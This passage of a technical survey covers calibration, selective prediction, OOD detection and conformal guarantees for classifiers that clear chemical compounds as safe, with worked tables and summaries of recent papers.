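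With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by the temperature T. In the example of 10,000 compounds, a temperature of 1.19 would raise the 0.1% predictions to 0.3% and lower the 60% predictions to 58%, which would nearly eliminate the calibration error.

Temperature scaling improves the calibration part of the score, but with two classes it leaves the order of the compounds unchanged. If a hazardous compound has a predicted hazard probability of 0.1% and a harmless one has 0.4%, the hazardous one remains lower at every temperature, and any threshold low enough to refer it also refers the harmless one. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of some cases, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided, but it still adjusts only one number and uses no information about which cases are unfamiliar.

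### Calibration under shift

A temperature chosen on familiar data may be wrong for new data. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by distorting photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, they compared a single network, the same network after temperature scaling and an ensemble of ten networks. The table gives the median ECE across the distorted versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded.

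| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration, but much less when the distortion was severe. On advertising data, where Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the input categories, it made calibration worse, raising the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113. Ensembles did best overall, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

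Artificial distortions may not represent the changes that occur in use. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, including new mammography scanners and different stains for tissue samples. Classifiers built on foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of data, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembles also improved calibration.

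For single models, the most effective step was to add unrelated images to the calibration data, about one for every ten familiar images. Photographs of textures improved calibration even for medical scans. With unrelated images added, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. But adding them often worsened calibration on familiar images, and it tended to worsen calibration for ensembles. For ensembles, it was better to calibrate each member on familiar data before averaging.

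Results on drug data are less encouraging. Friesacher and colleagues split AstraZeneca's records from 15 laboratory tests by date, trained models on the earlier compounds and evaluated them on the later ones. In seven of the tests, each specific to one drug target, the compounds changed considerably over time as chemists moved between chemical series. In five of these seven, a single network's calibration error matched that of an ensemble of 25. The more elaborate methods brought clearer gains in the eight general tests, where the compounds changed less and a laboratory would have less need of them.

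In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures. The networks were well calibrated on clear images, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and the ECE of the networks trained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Calibration on clear images hardly predicted which networks would be best calibrated under cloud. An output layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Lehmann and colleagues also checked 152 papers on such models, and none reported a calibration measure.

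Newer training methods continue to reduce calibration error. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of distortion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The distortions are again artificial, so the result is little evidence of how well calibrated a classifier would be on data from a new scanner or a new chemical series.

Another approach is to give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new inputs. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this works only if the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same and the labelled examples cover every kind of new input. The earlier compounds with an untested ring violate the second condition because there are no similar labelled examples to reweight.

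### Testing the split into kinds

A classifier whose overall probabilities are calibrated may still attribute its uncertainty to the wrong source. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of X-rays for which a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half the patients may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one label per scan, half the labels are positive in either case, so ordinary calibration tests only the total uncertainty.

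A second, independent label for each scan shows how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. The two labels disagree half the time if every scan is ambiguous and never if every scan is clear. More generally, two independent tests of a compound with true hazard probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the observed disagreement rate estimates the average of p(1 − p), the aleatoric part of the total variance. For compounds with a prediction of 50%, the total variance is 0.25. A disagreement rate of 50% would mean that all of it is aleatoric, and a rate of zero would mean that all of it is epistemic.

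Ahdritz and colleagues generalize this to "higher-order calibration". Suppose half the models in an ensemble predict a hazard probability of 0 and the other half predict 1. The ensemble is higher-order calibrated if half of all compounds with that set of predictions have a true probability of 0 and the other half have a true probability of 1. They prove, without any assumptions about the data, that the aleatoric estimate is then correct on average for those compounds. Two labels per case are enough for the variance split, but the entropy split needs more for a close approximation.

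The labels for each case must be independent, because two laboratories that test the same contaminated sample may agree for the wrong reason. Some outcomes, such as whether a patient develops a disease, happen only once and so can't be sampled repeatedly. The method in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition* can use the separate labels when several people have labelled each case. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly measures calibration against the spread of human labels instead of a single label per case.

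### Joint calibration with JUCAL

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) adjusts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, using only one label per case. It starts with a trained ensemble and divides every model's raw scores by a number c₁, as in temperature scaling, which mainly changes the aleatoric part. It then multiplies each model's distance from the ensemble's average score by a second number, c₂, which changes how much the models disagree. The resulting scores are converted into probabilities and averaged. The method tries many pairs of c₁ and c₂ and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out examples.

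The table shows the effect on two invented compounds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that the compound is hazardous.

| Compound | Log-odds from three models | Uncorrected | Temperature 1.3 | c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | −8, −7, −6 | 0.12% | 0.58% | 0.63% |
| Familiar | −6.6, −6.6, −6.6 | 0.14% | 0.62% | 0.14% |

With the temperature, the laboratory would refer both compounds at a threshold of 0.5%. With c₂ = 3, the scores of the scarce compound become −10, −7 and −4, and the −4 raises its averaged prediction above the threshold. The familiar compound's prediction does not change because its models agree. This reverses the order of the two compounds, which a temperature applied to the averaged prediction cannot do.

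Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text-classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it, using ensembles of 5 and 50 language models. They report reductions in log loss of up to 15% in the abstract, but up to 30% for ensembles of five in the results section. On most datasets, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 with temperature scaling, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction. JUCAL also improved the ranking of cases, meaning that texts belonging to a class more reliably received a higher probability for that class than texts that did not. Scaling each model separately before averaging improved this ranking too, so not all of the gain comes from c₂.

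With more training data, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six tasks for the ensembles of 50 and on five of six for the smaller ensembles, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. This is the expected pattern, but it does not directly test whether the uncertainty is divided correctly between the two. Log loss depends only on the averaged probability, so an ensemble can predict well overall and still divide the uncertainty wrongly. Repeated labels for the same cases would allow a direct test.

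Heiss and colleagues used rather large calibration sets and list tests on other kinds of data as future work. A more serious limit for clearing cases as safe is that c₂ can only enlarge disagreement that already exists. If all the models give the novel compound the same low score, their distance from the average is zero whatever the value of c₂.

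## How rejection is measured

Rejection depends mainly on the order of the probabilities, while calibration concerns their size. If a classifier refers its least certain cases first, its wrong verdicts should be among the least certain. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out that averaging several models may improve the order by removing errors about which only one model was confident, even if it worsens the ECE by pulling the probabilities towards the middle. Temperature scaling leaves the order unchanged when there are two classes.

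### The risk-coverage curve

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses coverage and selective risk to describe a classifier that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of cases that receive a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Each confidence threshold gives one pair of values, and plotting risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve.

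The table shows an invented test of ten compounds. The classifier assigns each compound to the more likely class, and its confidence is the probability of that class. In each row, the last two columns give the risk if the classifier accepts that row's prediction and all those above it.

| Rank | Hazard probability | Confidence | Truth | Verdict | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
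| 1 | 1% | 99% | harmless | right | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% | hazardous | wrong | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | hazardous | right | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 4% | 96% | harmless | right | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | harmless | right | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 93% | 93% | harmless | wrong | 33% | 20% |
| 7 | 8% | 92% | harmless | right | 29% | 20% |
| 8 | 15% | 85% | harmless | right | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 30% | 70% | hazardous | wrong | 33% | 30% |
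| 10 | 60% | 60% | hazardous | right | 30% | 30% |

Referring more cases does not always make the remaining verdicts safer. At a coverage of 50%, one of the five accepted verdicts is wrong, so the selective risk is 20%. At a coverage of 20%, only two verdicts are accepted and the second most confident is wrong, so the selective risk is 50%.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks, which is 0.279 for the classifier in the table. Lower is better, but a high value can come from an inaccurate classifier or from one that ranks cases poorly by confidence. *When should we trust the annotation?*, a 2026 paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, therefore compares the AURC with the values for a perfect and a random ranking. With three errors in ten cases, a perfect ranking would give 0.065 and a random one 0.30 on average. The classifier's AURC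 is 91% of the way from perfect to random, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which cases to refer.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommended AURC as the main measure because it combines accuracy and how well confidence ranks the cases in one number. Some of the same researchers withdrew that advice in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), arguing that AURC depends too much on a few very confident errors. Selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of accepted cases, so a single error has a large effect when only the most confident few are accepted. In a test of 10,000 cases, an error at the most confident rank adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle.

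Traub and colleagues instead use the generalized risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all cases, including referred ones. The area under its curve (AUGRC) is 0.16 in the table. In the AUGRC, an error at the first rank counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

AURC and AUGRC can rank two systems differently. Suppose two classifiers each give ten verdicts, ranked from most to least confident. The first makes two errors, at ranks 1 and 10, and the second makes three, at ranks 4, 5 and 7. The second is less accurate and also orders its verdicts slightly worse, placing an error below a correct verdict in 48% of pairs compared with 50% for the first. Yet the second has the better AURC, 0.242 against 0.303. AUGRC correctly ranks the first as better, at 0.11 against 0.17.

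Traub and colleagues found such a reversal on CIFAR-10, where a few confident errors affected AURC more than better accuracy and better ranking did. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. The most confident errors on CIFAR-10 were often on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, so a developer who relied on AURC might choose a method because of labelling mistakes.

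AURC's weighting has some merit when false clearances are serious, because the most confident errors pass even a strict threshold. But a laboratory that uses a single threshold can measure the errors at that threshold and needs neither area. Toure and Stephens warn that a method can have a good area because it does well at coverages of 50% to 70% and still be the worse choice at 80%.

Rounding can also spoil the order of the scores. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round near-certain probabilities to exactly 1, which makes the most confident cases indistinguishable. For one network on CIFAR-10, using more digits raised the share of pairs in the right order from 86% to 95%. A clearing classifier should store its scores at high precision, because the cases it clears have hazard probabilities near zero.

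### The false clearance rate

AURC and AUGRC, as researchers usually calculate them, give every wrong verdict the same weight. In the table, the error at rank 2 is a hazardous compound labelled harmless, and the error at rank 6 is a harmless compound labelled hazardous. At the earlier costs, the first would cost 1,000 units and the second only the 5 units for a review, yet swapping them would leave the whole curve unchanged. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that AURC is the same for any two systems whose errors have the same ranks, even if the errors have different costs.

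A clearing classifier gives only one verdict, "safe", so its coverage is the share of cases it clears. Its false clearance rate is the share of cleared cases that are hazardous. With a threshold of 20%, the classifier in the table would clear six compounds, one of them hazardous, so its false clearance rate is 17%. The corresponding confidence threshold of 80% accepts eight verdicts and has a selective risk of 25%. The difference comes from the compounds at ranks 3 and 6, which a clearing classifier would refer.

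The false clearance rate should be reported together with the miss rate, which is the share of hazardous cases that the classifier clears. In the earlier test of 10,000 compounds, 30 of the 9,900 cleared compounds were hazardous, so the false clearance rate was 0.3%. But the test contained 90 hazardous compounds, so the miss rate was one third. Clearing every compound would have given a false clearance rate of 0.9% and a miss rate of 100%. Medical studies usually report sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate.

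Toure and Stephens's main safety measure is a miss rate calculated only on cases that the system does not refer. They consider accuracy misleading because about 70% of their test cases are harmless. For a system that clears cases, it is better to divide by all hazardous cases, including those referred. If referred cases are left out, a system that refers 99 of 100 hazardous cases and clears the last one has a miss rate of 100%.

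### AUROC, FPR95 and base rates

To test a novelty score, researchers mix in-distribution and OOD inputs and check whether the score separates them. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. Like AURC, it covers all thresholds, including some that would refer half of the in-distribution inputs.

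FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The name stands for the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, where "positive" means in-distribution, as in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026). If a paper counts OOD inputs as the positives, its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs referred at the threshold that refers 95% of OOD inputs.

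Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the system's results in practice do. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the FPR95 is 30%. The system refers 70 of the OOD inputs and lets 30 through. It also refers 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs (5%), so only 12% of the 565 referrals are OOD. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of OOD inputs.

| OOD inputs in 10,000 | OOD accepted | OOD referred | Ordinary inputs referred | OOD share of referrals |
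|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | about 500 | 1% |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 450 | 61% |

A novelty check can save money even when few of its referrals are OOD. Suppose 30% of OOD compounds are hazardous and the classifier would otherwise clear every input. In the middle row, the 565 reviews cost 2,825 units and prevent 21 false clearances, which would have cost 21,000. In the first row, which has the same AUROC and FPR95, about 507 reviews cost 2,535 units and prevent only about two false clearances, which would have cost about 2,100, so the laboratory would do slightly better with a higher novelty threshold or no novelty check.

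### Whether to detect errors or OOD inputs

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score detects OOD inputs, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor, a component that blocks unsafe predictions, should catch the classifier's errors rather than detect OOD inputs. Blocking an unfamiliar input that the classifier handles correctly gains nothing, and errors on familiar inputs do just as much harm as errors on OOD ones.

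They also argue that the boundary between familiar and OOD inputs is often arbitrary. When they brightened photographs moderately, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, and it is hard to say whether such pictures are still in-distribution. Jaeger and colleagues make the same argument with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. If it correctly answers "ape" for a breed missing from the training data, an OOD-detection benchmark may still require it to reject the picture.

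To test how much a perfect OOD detector would help, Guérin and colleagues told the system which inputs were OOD. They used two networks and 27 collections of OOD images, which showed new classes, had changes such as blur, or had been altered to fool the network. Even when the OOD images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of the tests, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more with the other kinds of OOD images.

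The share of errors that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector misses depends on the mix of inputs. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the classifier misclassifies all of them and 5% of the rest, a perfect OOD detector misses 495 of the 595 errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that the best ones for detecting OOD inputs were not always the best for detecting errors.

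When a classifier clears cases as safe, it is better to judge a monitor by whether it catches errors, specifically false clearances, than by whether it detects OOD inputs. But an error-based test has a weakness when there are only two classes. A compound with a new structure is still either harmless or hazardous, so the classifier may be right about it by luck, whereas in a benchmark with new classes it is always wrong about an OOD picture because the correct answer is not among its options. If all the OOD compounds in the test happen to be harmless, a monitor that ignores novelty will miss no false clearances among them, although the next new structure may be toxic. It therefore makes sense to report OOD detection as well, particularly if nobody has tested the OOD cases in the laboratory.

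A more recent proposal, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), evaluates both tasks together on a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs, with one threshold for confidence and another for novelty. Its version of AURC uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so adding the second score can never worsen the result. This makes it an optimistic bound, because in deployment, developers must choose the thresholds before they know the labels. Unlike the straight-line rule, separate thresholds also cannot combine two moderate doubts into a reason to reject an input.

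### How many cleared cases to check

Suppose a laboratory tests a random sample of cleared compounds and finds no hazards. If the false clearance rate is r, the chance of this result in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.5% and 598 tests, the chance is 5%, which is why the earlier figure was about 600 clean tests for 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean tests.

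Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple approximation to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication. With no events in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. Each hazard found raises the number of tests needed:

| Hazards found | Tests for a limit of 0.5% | Tests for a limit of 0.1% |
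|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 10,500 |

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, also recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for adverse effects. If the laboratory test detects only 80% of hazards, 600 clean results support an upper limit of about 0.6% instead of 0.5%. The tests must also be independent. Six hundred compounds from one chemical series may all be harmless for the same reason, in which case they provide little evidence about other series.

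Setting an upper limit on the miss rate requires a sample of hazardous cases, which is harder to collect when hazards are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier clears fewer than 5% of hazards, a laboratory needs a sample of 59 hazardous compounds, and the classifier must refer all of them. If 0.9% of compounds are hazardous, the laboratory would have to test about 6,600 random compounds to find 59.

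### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The numbers in the table apply only if the laboratory fixed its threshold beforehand. If it tries ten thresholds on the same data and keeps the best, one of them may look safe by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, showing that the hazard rate among cleared compounds is below 0.5% then requires about 1,060 cleared compounds with no hazards among them.

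Geifman and El-Yaniv use this correction in their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk. The user chooses a maximum selective risk and a confidence level. The algorithm sorts labelled examples held out of training by the classifier's confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It uses the number of errors among the accepted examples to calculate an upper limit on the true risk. If this limit is below the chosen maximum, the algorithm tries a more lenient threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Because each step halves the range, 5,000 examples require only 13 thresholds, so the correction is small.

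In a test on CIFAR-10, the algorithm had to choose a threshold that would keep the risk (the error rate among accepted images) at or below 1% with 99.9% confidence. The threshold it chose accepted 79% of new images, and 0.92% of those were misclassified. To apply the method to clearing compounds as safe, one would rank them by hazard probability and count an error only when a hazardous compound is cleared. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses the same algorithm in chemistry and reports the coverage (the share of cases accepted) at a range of target risks.

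Guarantees are hard to obtain with little data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five scores on CIFAR-10 at a target risk of 5%, correcting for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. Under this correction, a threshold needs at least 171 accepted examples to guarantee the target, even if it makes no errors. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scores could not meet the target at any threshold, so a system using either one would have had to refer every image. Both used the distance between an image's features and the average for its predicted class.

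With 1,000 labelled images, all the scores met the target. The entropy-based score accepted 85% of the test images, and 2.05% of those were misclassified. Gogulapati warns against confusing the 5% target, the upper limit calculated from the labelled sample, and the observed 2.05%. Only the upper limit justifies the guarantee. The experiment used one network and no shifted images, so it shows how the guarantee works but doesn't test whether distances help with OOD inputs.

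### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Suppose a laboratory has 999 labelled compounds that it did not use for training. For each, it calculates one minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label, then takes the 990th smallest of these values. If that value is 0.97, the set for a new compound includes every label with a probability of at least 3%. A compound with a hazard probability of 2% gets only the label "harmless", so the laboratory clears it. One with 10% gets both labels, and the laboratory refers it.

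The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a bad one, but it applies to both classes combined. If 0.9% of compounds are hazardous, a system that always gives the single label "harmless" is right 99.1% of the time, so it satisfies the 99% guarantee even though it clears every hazardous compound.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, let the user limit other losses. For clearing, a laboratory could collect n hazardous compounds and count a loss of 1 for each that the classifier clears. It would then lower the clearing threshold until

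(number cleared + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable miss rate. With 99 hazardous compounds and an α of 5%, the classifier may clear four of them. With an α of 1%, it may clear none.

For a limit of 1%, conformal risk control needs 99 hazardous compounds, while the earlier calculation would require about 300. It needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the expected loss is an average over both the new case and the labelled sample. If many laboratories each collected their own 99 compounds, their average miss rate would be at most 1%, but some of them would have a rate above 1%. If a laboratory sets its threshold just low enough to refer all 99, its true miss rate has a 37% chance of being above 1% and a 14% chance of being above 2%.

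Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of the gut, aiming for a network to miss no more than 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the network missed 9.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A hospital has only one such division, so its network could miss more than 10%.

The method also requires that the loss never rises when the system becomes more cautious. The miss rate meets this condition, but the false clearance rate does not. In the ten-compound table, lowering the clearing threshold from 20% to 3% raises the false clearance rate from one in six to one in two, because the system refers four harmless compounds it had cleared before and still clears the hazardous one. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that the risk among accepted cases is harder to control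 because its denominator also varies.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer two guarantees. One limits the expected loss per incoming case, and the other limits the expected loss per accepted case. Suppose a system receives 10,000 compounds and wrongly clears five of them. The error rate per incoming compound is 0.05%, however many it clears. The error rate per cleared compound is also about 0.05% if it clears 9,900, but 5% if it clears only 100. Bai and Jin recommend the first guarantee when total harm must stay within a fixed limit, and the second when every accepted case should have a low risk. A chemist about to handle a cleared compound needs the second guarantee.

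### Conformal tests for OOD inputs

The same idea can set a threshold for a novelty score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new input with n in-distribution inputs held out of training:

p = (1 + number of held-out inputs that look at least as novel) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 held-out compounds have a novelty score at least as high as the new compound's, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A laboratory that refers every compound with a p of at most 0.05 will refer at most 5% of in-distribution compounds on average. This guarantee holds even if the novelty score does not separate OOD compounds from in-distribution ones. In the base-rate example, it limits the number of needless referrals (495) but not the number of OOD inputs that pass (30).

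Bates and colleagues also show how to limit the false discovery rate, the share of ordinary inputs among those flagged. This is useful when investigators have little time, as in fraud detection, but it is usually the wrong aim when clearing cases as safe. In the example, 88% of referrals were ordinary inputs. Lowering this to 10% with the same score would mean referring fewer compounds and letting more OOD ones through.

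Like conformal risk control, the basic test is valid only on average over held-out samples. Bates and colleagues give a stricter version that holds for one particular held-out sample with a chosen probability. They also warn against using Fisher's test, a standard method for combining p-values, to check whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. The p-values all depend on the same held-out sample, so they are not independent. If the batch is three times as large as the held-out sample, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes about 20%.

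### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that later cases come from the same population as the labelled sample. Suppose a laboratory finds no hazards among 3,000 cleared compounds and concludes that the false clearance rate is below 0.1%. A year later, 1% of the compounds it clears belong to a new chemical series, and 30% of that series is hazardous. The false clearance rate may now be as high as

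0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30% = 0.4%

which is four times the limit. The earlier sample contained no compounds from the series, so making it larger would not have helped.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to adjust conformal risk control by reweighting the labelled cases. Reweighting has the same limits here as it does for calibration. For arbitrary changes, they prove a bound that grows with the distance between the old and new joint distributions of cases and labels. The laboratory would need labelled cases from the new population to estimate this distance, and it could use those cases to measure the false clearance rate directly.

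A new random sample may also miss the problem. A sample of 600 cleared compounds would include about six from the new series, with a 16% chance that none of these is hazardous. If the laboratory instead tests ten compounds from the new series, it has a 97% chance of finding a hazard. A novelty score can help select those ten if it ranks the new series as unusual.

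## Controlled experiments: does each score respond to the kind of doubt it is named for?

A laboratory can use a novelty score to find a new chemical series only if the score rises for that series. An epistemic estimate is useful only if it rises when the model has learned too little and does not change when a case is merely ambiguous. Researchers test this by changing one source of doubt, such as the clarity of the images or the amount of training data, and recording which scores change. Most scores respond to the kind of doubt they are named for, but many also respond to the other kinds.

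### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

Ordinary test sets contain few truly ambiguous cases. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, took the 300 images with the highest entropy from a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits and judged only 18 of them ambiguous. The others were either malformed or clear digits that gave the network no good reason to be unsure.

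Weiss and colleagues therefore generated ambiguous images. For each pair of classes, such as 3 and 8, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. The training kept the 3s and the 8s in two separate clusters, so images rebuilt from points between the clusters had features of both digits. They kept only the test images whose estimated probabilities for the two classes differed by at most 0.25. They did the same with small pictures of clothing.

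Such images would normally be unfamiliar as well as ambiguous, which would spoil the experiment, so Weiss and colleagues added 20,000 other ambiguous images to the training data. The resulting classifiers ranked the correct digit first for only 53% of the ambiguous test images, but ranked it in their top two for 98%. For classifiers trained without ambiguous images, the top-two figure was only 64%.

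Weiss and colleagues then tested 16 scores on four kinds of difficult input: ambiguous images, adversarial images (altered slightly to fool a particular network), corrupted images, and invalid images (clothing shown to the digit classifier or digits shown to the clothing classifier). The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind from ordinary images, with the digit classifier first and the clothing classifier second.

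| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Mutual information of 20 networks | 0.84 / 0.57 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

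Entropy was best at finding ambiguous images and weaker on everything else, while the Mahalanobis distance was weakest on ambiguous images. Its AUROC of 0.31 on them is worse than chance, meaning that it usually rated them as more familiar than ordinary images, perhaps because the training data contained thousands of images from the same generator. A system that relied on this distance alone would tend to clear the ambiguous cases first.

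Mutual information, the epistemic estimate, should have stayed near 0.5 on the ambiguous images because the classifiers had seen plenty of similar ones. It was close for clothing, at 0.57, but reached 0.84 for digits, the same as for corrupted images. A developer who trusted it might have paid for more examples of digits that nobody can read with certainty.

The autoencoder error measures how badly an autoencoder trained on familiar images rebuilds a new image. It detected clothing among digits almost perfectly, but it detected digits among clothing no better than chance. Apparently an autoencoder that can rebuild detailed pictures of clothing can rebuild simple digits too.

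These are small grey images, and many of the ambiguous clothing pictures, such as a cross between a shoe and a bag, could not occur in reality. Weiss and colleagues also warn that a stronger adversarial attack could push the network's confidence in the wrong class close to 100%, which would make entropy useless for detecting the attack.

### Agreement with human labels

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) used the natural ambiguity of photographs instead. Several people had labelled each image in ImageNet's validation set, and the entropy of their labels served as the true aleatoric uncertainty. The paper tested 18 methods of estimating uncertainty, all built on the same type of pretrained network.

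For nearly every method, the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and human disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order, but ties in the human labels make that impossible, so it is unclear how much the methods could improve.

Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions for each image, which allows the entropy split. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78 for every method and as high as 0.99, so an image with a high value for one usually had a high value for the other. A laboratory with estimates like these would have trouble telling the disputed compound from the scarce one.

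Some of this correlation is real. Ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network also learns less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues compared human disagreement with the models' epistemic estimates and estimated that this effect explains a correlation of at most 0.45. Both measures are noisy, which lowers the measured correlation, so the true figure may be higher. However, artificially adding epistemic uncertainty to the data did not reduce the correlation by much.

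*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) rejects correlation as a test of separation. It argues that if the two kinds of doubt tend to occur together, accurate estimates of them must also be correlated. It proposes changing one kind of doubt while holding the other fixed.

### Changing one kind of doubt at a time

In their first experiment, de Jong and colleagues trained classifiers on 1% to 100% of a dataset. This affects how much a model can learn but not how ambiguous the cases are, so only the epistemic estimate should change. In the second experiment, they randomly swapped the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate.

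Their Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) combines four correlations between an estimate and the classifier's error rate:

UDE = [(1 − r₁) + (1 − r₂) + |r₃| + |r₄|] / 4

Here r₁ is the correlation for the aleatoric estimate as the labels get noisier, and r₂ is the one for the epistemic estimate as the training data shrink. Both should be 1. Cross-talk is measured by r₃, for the epistemic estimate as the labels get noisier, and r₄, for the aleatoric estimate as the training data shrink. Both should be 0. A perfect pair of estimates has a UDE of 0. If both estimates just rose and fell with the error rate, all four correlations would be 1 and the UDE would be 0.5, so a pair with that score may be no more informative than total uncertainty reported twice.

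The entropy split had an average UDE between 0.36 and 0.46 on four datasets (two of images, one of wine measurements and one of brain signals), depending on how the predictions were produced. An alternative that follows Kendall and Gal, in which the network estimates the noise in its own raw scores, did worse, at 0.51 to 0.73. The table shows the correlations for three ensembles that used the entropy split.

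| Correlation with the error rate | Ideal | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate, noisier labels (r₁) | 1 | 0.927 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| Epistemic estimate, less data (r₂) | 1 | 0.958 | 0.734 | 0.974 |
| Epistemic estimate, noisier labels (r₃) | 0 | 0.312 | 0.985 | ±0.015 |
| Aleatoric estimate, less data (r₄) | 0 | −0.902 | 0.904 | ±0.947 |
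| UDE | 0 | 0.332 | 0.545 | 0.248 |

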